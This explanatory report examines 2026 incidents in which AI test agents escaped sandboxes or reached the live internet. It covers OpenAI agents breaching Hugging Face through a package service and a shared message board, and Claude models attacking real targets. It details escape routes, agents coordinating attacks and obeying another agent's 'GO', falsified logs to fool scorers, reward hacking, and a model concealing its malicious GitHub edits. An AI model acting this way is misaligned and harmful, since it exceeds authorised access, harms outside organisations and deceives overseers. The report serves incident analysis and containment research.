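These percentages are not estimates for ordinary use, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to be tempting and switched off the safeguards its products normally have. A sandbox with fewer flaws would also give a model fewer chances. The comparison between models is more informative. The newer models misuse outside resources far less often than Mythos 5, even though they are more capable in several respects.

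### Why repeated runs matter

A small risk in each run becomes a large one when a company runs an agent thousands of times. If each run has a chance *p* of escape and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one escape in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping its sandbox on each run. The chance that it stays inside for all of 10,000 runs is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one escape is about 63%. With 1,000 runs, the chance of an escape is about 10%, and with 30,000 it is 95%.

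A short test without an escape is only weak evidence that escapes are rare. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without an escape to be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 10,000. SandboxEscapeBench runs each scenario five times. If a model fails all five, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends to 43%.

If runs share information, an estimate that assumes they are independent can be far too low. For example, an escape might require two discoveries, each of which one run in 100 makes. A run working alone has a one in 10,000 chance of making both, so the chance of an escape in 500 separate runs is about 5%. But if the agents can leave notes in shared storage, one run can record the first discovery and another can record the second. After 500 runs, there is a 99% chance that the notes contain both, and the next agent can combine them.

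A shared sandbox design can make the estimate wrong in the other direction. Suppose one design in 100 has a flaw, and one run in 100 escapes when the flaw is present. The average risk is again one in 10,000 per run. A company that uses a single design for all 10,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of any escape, because its design is probably sound. But if the design has the flaw, the company should expect about 100 escapes.

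The operator can also keep the risk from building up by acting on early warnings. Suppose one run in 10,000 escapes, and one in 100 tries to escape but only crashes the sandbox. If the operator halts all runs at the first crash and fixes the weakness before restarting, the chance of an escape before that crash is about 1%. If the system simply restarts after each crash, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 63%.

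## How did OpenAI's test agents get into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face. The agents had no direct internet access, but the internal service that supplied them with software packages did. They found ways to make it send requests for them. They also used it to leave each other messages, so hundreds of agents that should have worked alone could share credentials, tools and discoveries.

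OpenAI first explained the incident on 21 July, while it was still investigating. Its 26 August technical report supersedes that statement and traces the events back to the spring.

### The test and its sandbox

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must build a working attack. As in SandboxEscapeBench, the agent proves it succeeded by submitting a flag. Some tasks are probably impossible, because the vulnerability gives an attacker nothing useful. OpenAI later found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks.

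*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the experimental model to persist at long tasks and to work with other agents.

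OpenAI ran the test without its production classifiers, so the sandbox had to contain the agents. The package service was JFrog's Artifactory, which OpenAI ran on its own machines. The service's internet access was one weakness, and another was that agents could see traces of one another's activity in it.

### May and June: notes between agents

The events that led to the break-in began two months earlier, during training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files from Google Drive although the agent's sandbox had no internet access. The agent tried to make the package service fetch the files. It failed, but in the process it stored a file on the service.

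On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file for another task left a note on the package service asking for it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to leave their own. They could do this without hacking because OpenAI had given many workloads the same credential for the service, and it let them store files as well as download packages. A separate, read-only credential for each run would probably have prevented this first message board.

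By 26 May, agents had used information from the board to help find a flaw that let them send internet requests through the package service. The service violated the principle of least privilege because it needed to reach only a few public package collections, but an agent could make it contact almost any address.

On the same day, agents in an unrelated training task found six Hugging Face credentials that their owners had exposed online. The agents used the credentials to create a repository and a small relay on Hugging Face's platform. This happened more than six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, and OpenAI has no evidence that the earlier activity contributed to that attack.

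An OpenAI team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. Its observations did not reach the people who led the response in July, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report. The summary says these early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, while the technical report says only that they "could have".

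The agents' access grew in June. The experimental model's training started on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym combined the shared credential with a previously unknown flaw in the package service to gain administrator rights over it. They created their own accounts and ran commands on the service for more than a week.

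OpenAI had a clear chance to stop the agents on 27 June. A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program checks many machines for network services it could connect to. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a route into the network. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI had no firm rule that agents crossing a security boundary must be stopped until someone understands why they crossed it.

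### 4 to 8 July: a partial repair

Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the package service and it stopped working. Responders investigating the outage the next day found the unauthorised accounts and realised that someone or something had gained administrator control of the service. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

OpenAI then built a new copy of the service. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions that the agents had used and limited the kinds of request they could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. The rebuild erased the message board, but only as a side effect. Although the people who responded on 27 June had found the board, the leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents had been communicating.

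The tests resumed on 7 July. Shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the new service came online, agents were on the internet again. By that afternoon, they had also found another way to leave messages on the service.

The repair failed because it fixed particular flaws without changing the design. The new service could still contact the internet, and agents could still see what agents from other runs had left on the service. Cutting off the service's outside access before restarting the tests would have been slower and less convenient, but it would not have depended on finding every flaw.

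### 8 to 13 July: the intrusion

The main message board appeared late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. The agents named themselves, assigned work to one another and set rules for who could change shared files.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. OpenAI's egress control blocked that connection, but it didn't cover the route through the package service, which the agent then used to get out.

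Agents also took over a poorly protected application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. The application hosted CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym. It let the agents run programs and send requests from outside OpenAI's network, more freely than they could through the package service. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, all of which allowed uploads. It posted them on the message board, where any other agent could use them.

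The break-in began early on Saturday 11 July. An agent uploaded a malicious dataset, and Hugging Face's servers disclosed private files when they processed it, including credentials for the production systems. About 11 hours later, agents were running their own commands on those servers. In less than 13 more hours, they went from controlling one worker (a program that processes datasets) to having administrator-level access in several groups of machines.

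Hugging Face's own controls had failed too. Its servers processed files from strangers in an environment containing credentials that gave access to other internal systems. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

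About 700 agents joined the attack. Activity fell sharply at around 01:30 on 12 July, when many of them stopped at once, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but it thinks an outside process ended their runs, because the agents had not been discussing an approaching limit. Most of the agents had already stopped by the time Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

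### 16 to 21 July: finding the source

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model had carried it out. Its staff had reconstructed the attack with an open model after commercial models refused to do so. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were still attacking its own research systems. On 13 July, they had used another unknown flaw to regain administrator rights over the package service. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the service's storage, and used them to regain that access. Agents also escaped from the package service's container through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel. Patching the kernel promptly could have blocked this step. They also became administrators of a research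 cluster, a group of machines that OpenAI manages together.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC that day. The company began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, the agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud storage service and took control of the machine running the container. Much of the damage to OpenAI's own systems occurred after the alert. The responders had no tool that could quickly halt every run of a particular test.

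The link to Hugging Face emerged on 20 July. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked them because its attacker had used the same credentials. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

### The damage

At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 dataset workers and gained full control of at least one production machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for databases, cloud services, the company's private network and its messaging platform. They also changed one private repository and started an automated build from it, but none of their changes reached a released product.

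The effect on Hugging Face's customers was much smaller. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's timeline, which lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. All five appeared to relate to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read technical records of search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, and verified that the software it distributes was clean.

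OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or on how its products ran, but the damage to its research environment was extensive. On 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages. The agents had also replaced a trusted container image, the template from which a container starts, with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran the replacement.

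In an update to its July statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

The incident probably did not trigger a legal duty to report. California's SB 53, a law on the safety of the most capable AI models, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes these as risks that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

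The break-in is not known to have caused injuries or damage on that scale. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official in the state's emergency services office, told a hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". But legal commentators at LawAI call it "far from clear" whether the incident would have to be reported under SB 53 or under similar laws in New York and Illinois. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force at the time.

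The public therefore learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A threshold that depends on actual harm gives regulators little information about near misses. Here, the most useful signs to report would have been those in May and June, which had caused almost no outside harm.

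OpenAI may still be liable for the incident itself. California's attorney general subpoenaed the company (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*) and then sued it, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Schneier has asked why there is no prosecution under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law mainly covers people who intentionally access a computer without permission, so careless containment might not be enough for a conviction.

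### Why the agents went so far

Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents that could do their task in the intended way had little need for help.

OpenAI also gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow, and the agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to probe their sandbox and join the board. The effect of longer reasoning is hard to separate from that of task difficulty, because an agent with an easy task finishes early, while one with an impossible task can keep working until its budget runs out. OpenAI's figures show that both factors were associated with bad behaviour, but not how much each contributed.

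The experimental model had also learned during training that cheating could earn a reward. OpenAI trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a grader rewards successful attempts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received the reward. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option to set the time. The agent took administrator control of its environment so that it could change the time, and this kind of solution also earned a reward.

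OpenAI reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that such probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the messaging habit spread from training in which agents were supposed to work together. The package service could also be misused during this period, so the model could learn from tasks in which a forbidden message or internet request had helped.

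Once the board existed, the agents influenced one another. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined the attack. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, treating that message as if it were permission from a person in charge.

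Other agents refused to take part. Some left the board after reading about the attack, which they called unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. This did not protect Hugging Face, because agents that share their results can carry on an attack even when others refuse.

### Where the accounts differ

The main disagreement is about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face. OpenAI said in its July statement that they were trying to get the test's solutions, and Hugging Face concluded the same in its timeline. METR and Redwood Research found that most of the agents were instead looking for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

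Within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, so they did not need to steal flags. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They hoped to learn from records on Hugging Face how the scorer made this check, so that they could fool it.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had generated. Attacking Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores.

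METR's explanation is better supported. Its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from recorded actions. In its August summary, OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also confirms that most agents already had the flag and were worried about the scorer. The motive affects the remedy, because a scorer that gave credit for correctly reporting an impossible task might have removed the agents' reason to attack, but keeping answers off the internet would not have done so.

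OpenAI and METR also differ on tampering. Both found that the agents tried to alter the records of their own actions to deceive the automatic scorer, with little or no sign of attempts to deceive human reviewers. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. However, METR found false entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, about 7%, where the agent had run a different command from the one on record. All the cases METR found were small tests, but they show that a log can mislead investigators if it relies on software an agent can change.

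METR cites an estimate that 30 to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to solve with the intended vulnerability, but only 22% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. One likely explanation is that models had solved some of the "impossible" tasks in another way, since OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got the flag.

METR's investigation had its own limits. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, without payment but with about $400,000 of free model use. OpenAI set the period they could study, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential information from their report. METR says the report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyse them. They found several errors in its analysis and expect they missed others.

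The investigators did not study the earlier events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's repairs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR reports that OpenAI told the agents to use only the intended vulnerability and warned them that they would fail if they used another method. The rule was clear, but it left the agents no legitimate way to pass an impossible task.

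### The repairs, and which ones OpenAI has tested

On 20 July, OpenAI took the emergency steps of blocking ExploitGym, removing the package service from its research containers and initially cutting off all outbound network access. By 25 July, it had also stopped all work with the experimental model. The lasting repairs were at different stages when OpenAI described them on 26 August.

| Repair | Status on 26 August | Published evidence |
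|---|---|---|
| A microVM around research workloads | Required since 20 July | No test results |
| Two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | In place or being installed for high-risk work | No test results |
| Automatic monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions | Required for training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | A test on records of the July incident |
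| Staff must pause an activity if they can't rule out danger within 30 minutes of a severe alert | In use | No results from drills or real alerts |
| A tool to halt all runs of one test or type of agent | In development | None |
| Automatic shutdown if staff do not respond | In development | None |
| Regular attacks by OpenAI's own models to find weak points | First assessments under way | No results |

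The evidence is strongest for monitoring. OpenAI says its current system would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had trained its monitors to better recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the test may overstate how well they would detect something new. An alert is also of little use if nobody acts on it. On 27 June, staff received one and correctly identified the cause, but let the run continue.

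The 30-minute rule deals with this problem more directly, because it makes a pause the default when staff are unsure. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so the whole process could take about an hour. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come before the agents read the 956 secrets. It would have been too slow to stop the first theft from Hugging Face, where the servers disclosed their credentials three minutes after the agent uploaded its dataset. A pause an hour later could still have prevented most of the damage, because the agents did not run commands on Hugging Face's systems until that afternoon.

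MicroVMs would have helped less against this attack, because the agents reached the internet through a service they were allowed to use. The two network layers are more relevant, provided they also restrict every service the agents can contact. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing those services for this reason. It has also tested its research systems with simulated attacks, but has not published the results.

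OpenAI tested two product safeguards that the ExploitGym runs lacked. In preliminary experiments, its production harness and instructions made the models far less likely to compromise infrastructure. An automatic reviewer, which checks risky commands before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI tested it on. Neither result shows whether the new sandbox would hold if a model ignored its instructions or the reviewer missed an action.

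OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification and stopping safely, and is building exercises that teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. OpenAI gave no measurements of whether the new training works, so the case for it then rested on the company's explanation of what had gone wrong.

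## What happened in cyber tests that had live internet access?

During cyber tests in 2026, Claude models attacked real people or organisations in at least five incidents. In four, a configuration mistake left open an internet connection that the testers believed was closed. In the fifth, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, these models did not have to break out of a sandbox to reach their victims.

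### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

After OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access and found three incidents across six runs. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and identified the incidents a day later. By 30 July it had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the attack.

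All three incidents happened in an environment run by Irregular. Each model was taking a capture-the-flag test, in which it had to break into another machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. The machines actually had internet access, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

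In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in the same firm's environment, dating from January.

| Model | False belief | Harm | Did it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January, one run) | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Gained administrator access to an outside system, took credentials and read one person's personal information | No. It ran out of tokens |
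| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company was a permitted target | Took credentials, reached several hundred rows of live data and deleted a user account | No. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | The internet was a simulation | Ran malicious code on 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database | No. The session timed out |
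| Internal research model (one run) | The internet was a replica, and nearby machines were targets for other contestants | Broke into one company's application and downloaded files | Yes, after it recognised a real company |

Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but wrongly concluded that it had permission to enter the company's system. The fictional company in its exercise had almost the same name as the real one, and the model found the real company's website after failing against the intended target. When Anthropic's researchers replayed the run and questioned the model along the way, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised to enter the system. When they then asked who had authorised it, the model always acknowledged that it had no permission.

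During its exercise, Mythos 5 found a document with instructions for staff to install a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. Early in the run, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026, which was the correct year.

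Mythos 5 spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the model's package within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that ran it belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them, so the damage was smaller than it could have been. But one of those systems exposed its credentials to the package, and the model used them.

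The test environment shut down the internal research model's target machine after 24 hours, partway through the model's run. The model then used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly decided that it was a sealed copy. It scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application before it recognised the company as real and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated the model's stopping as an encouraging sign. But when its researchers later replayed the run from the same moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts.

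### Why the first search missed an incident

The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own task impossible by giving its target a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised this and tried to abandon the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's evaluation harness. It tried seven more times. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the flag and found an open route to the internet.

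Anthropic missed this incident in July because it had used an AI agent to find the runs that might have had internet access, and the agent overlooked a set of them. Staff noticed the gap while gathering records for an outside review by METR. The 141,006 runs that Anthropic had checked therefore did not include every run that might have had internet access.

The company then widened its search to about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. It did not establish how many milder ones there were, and it relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models.

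In January, the Opus 4.6 version left its environment by the same route the research model used months later, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July. A single test of the connection at the start of the year would probably have exposed the fault.

### AISI's test with deliberate internet access

AISI connected its test agents to the internet so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it was comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs of seven models, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, both in a single run. Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according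 to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub and created several fake identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. It also hid instructions meant for other people's AI coding assistants. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

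When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer rejected the code, and another person who suspected it was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being alert.

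Mythos 5 had considered whether its surroundings were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes its reasoning that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but the model still appears to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise.

In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents taking the test could use them. Later agents found and used what it had left behind. OpenAI could shut down the shared package service its agents had communicated through, but AISI's agents used a public website, so even perfectly separate sandboxes would not have kept their runs independent.

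AISI discovered the activity through an alert about data leaving its systems over Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes and had stopped all the runs within an hour, a much faster response than OpenAI's in July. But the activity had started three days before the alert, which came from general security monitoring because AISI wasn't monitoring the evaluation itself.

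The task may have encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still acted out of bounds. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet. AISI says it had previously been unclear that models with alignment training would need such instructions.

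### The October replays

AISI's researchers then tested whether Mythos 5 would have stopped if it had better information about the maintainer. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes replays that used compaction, in which a harness replaces the long record of a task with a summary so that the model can keep working. The researchers took a summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its malicious code, removed misleading words such as "persona", and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person and that the internet was real. The model then continued from the edited summary, while a simulator without internet access generated a fictional result for each action.

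The added statements changed Mythos 5's answers about the attack but not its behavior. With about four of them, the model usually answered, when asked separately, that the attack would cause harm and was out of scope. With all 16, it gave such answers more often but still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs. That is still a high rate for such a clear instruction, although the model may give less weight to an instruction in a summary than to one in the user's prompt. The replays also began mid-attack, so they don't show how often better information would have kept the model from starting one.

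Five other models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also often continued the attack in cases where they said it would harm a real person. Opus 5.5 never continued it.

Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' reasoning, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Ordinary mistakes would probably have sometimes supported the opposite conclusion. The most common invalid argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, which the models took as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant.

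AISI also built 100 new simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was specific to this incident. Anthropic had run a similar test, using a simulated capture-the-flag task that a model could solve only by going out of scope. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in AISI's scenarios, and how often it took at least one severely harmful action in Anthropic's test.

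| Model | AISI: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Not tested |

Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both tests, but the results differ on how much the later Claude models improved. This is partly because the tests count different things. Anthropic included actions such as faking an identity, which may come well before any attack. The program running Anthropic's test also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give.

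A low score doesn't always indicate restraint. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not complete an attack, their reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so they might attack more often where it is easier. Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Claude models suspected that they were taking an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising a test.

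Another reason GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret is that in 89% of its runs, it correctly wrote that the results of its actions were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet, although the attacks were outside its instructions either way.

### What other companies disclosed

A misconfiguration at Irregular had also affected OpenAI's tests. In August, Meta published a statement about a misconfigured third-party cyber test of its model Muse Spark 1.1. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the test as another case of a model attacking real targets, along with several notices from OpenAI and a September report that a Google model had gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

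Irregular said that as models become more capable, testing environments need to be "more carefully controlled", according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. It also argued that the discoveries show the need for rigorous testing, and it promised a white paper. Anthropic accepted part of the blame and said both companies could have checked the connections and reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

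### A faulty set-up or a faulty model?

Anthropic's explanation changed considerably over six weeks. On 30 July, it called its three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so treating what they found as part of a simulation was arguably reasonable. Anthropic also noted that its newest model had stopped once it identified its target as real.

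By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in the models alongside the operational failure: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

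The best evidence for motivated reasoning comes from experiments on Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the PyPI incident, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled the evidence as real after only about 1 in every 100 actions. So the model could recognise a real system, but rarely did while pursuing the task.

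Another experiment is evidence that the model was reckless. In replays, the researchers added more signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to publishing the package. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

One of Anthropic's results seems to conflict with AISI's. When Anthropic inserted a line saying that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. In AISI's replays, plain statements that the maintainer was real had no such effect. The most likely reason is timing. Anthropic placed its line in the latest result the model saw, before the attack began, whereas AISI placed its statements in a summary of an attack that was well under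 way. Anthropic also found that a reminder to stay in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

The set-up explains much more of what the other three models in Anthropic's incidents did. Opus 4.7 contacted the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. A notice on the company's system saying access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a message from the operator forbidding access reduced it to zero. When the research model was offered a way to end a broken task without penalty, it always took it within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit without any such offer. Clearer limits and a working way to end the task would probably have prevented most of this harm, even with live internet access.

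Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to excuse. AISI had never told it that the internet was unavailable, yet it still decided that real people were simulated. A bad set-up alone can't explain why other models behaved very differently in the same replays. Mythos 5 also tried to hide what it had done on GitHub, whereas Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour in AISI's test to be severe.

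Anthropic did not find a single root cause, but it thinks one of its training decisions contributed. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with tasks designed to teach appropriate boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it much more usable, and now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on a broader set of these tasks averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

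Both explanations can be true, because the open connection made the harm possible and the model's faults determined what it did with the connection. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended.

Nearly all of this analysis comes from Anthropic, which trained the models, and the institute that ran one of the tests. Both arranged for METR to examine the incidents independently. Anthropic's agreement, initially for eight weeks, gives METR wide access to records and lets employees share confidential information with it.

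### Anthropic's practices for outside testers

After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cyber tests of its unreleased models. It resumed them with a set of practices for every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards, and says it follows the same practices internally. The table matches the main practices to the incidents.

| Practice | Where it would have helped | Where it would have fallen short |
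|---|---|---|
| Verify isolation before each test | All four incidents in Irregular's environment | AISI's test, where the connection was deliberate |
| Confirm that the task is solvable | AISI's runs with a mistaken prompt | Opus 4.6 and the research model, whose targets failed during the run |
| State limits as instructions | Opus 4.7 most clearly | Mythos 5, which often disregarded a limit after a few turns |
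| Monitor in real time | All five incidents | A monitor that trusts the model's own reasoning |

The case for verifying isolation is the strongest, because isolation works however the model reasons. By default, Anthropic wants the sandbox to connect to nothing outside it except the model, and the access keys to be kept outside the sandbox. Before the real test, the tester should have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

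Checking beforehand that a task can be solved would not have been enough for the research model or the early Opus 4.6, because both started with a working target. A tester could cover such cases by checking the target throughout the run and giving the model a reliable way to quit. The research model's replays suggest that a way to quit can be very effective.

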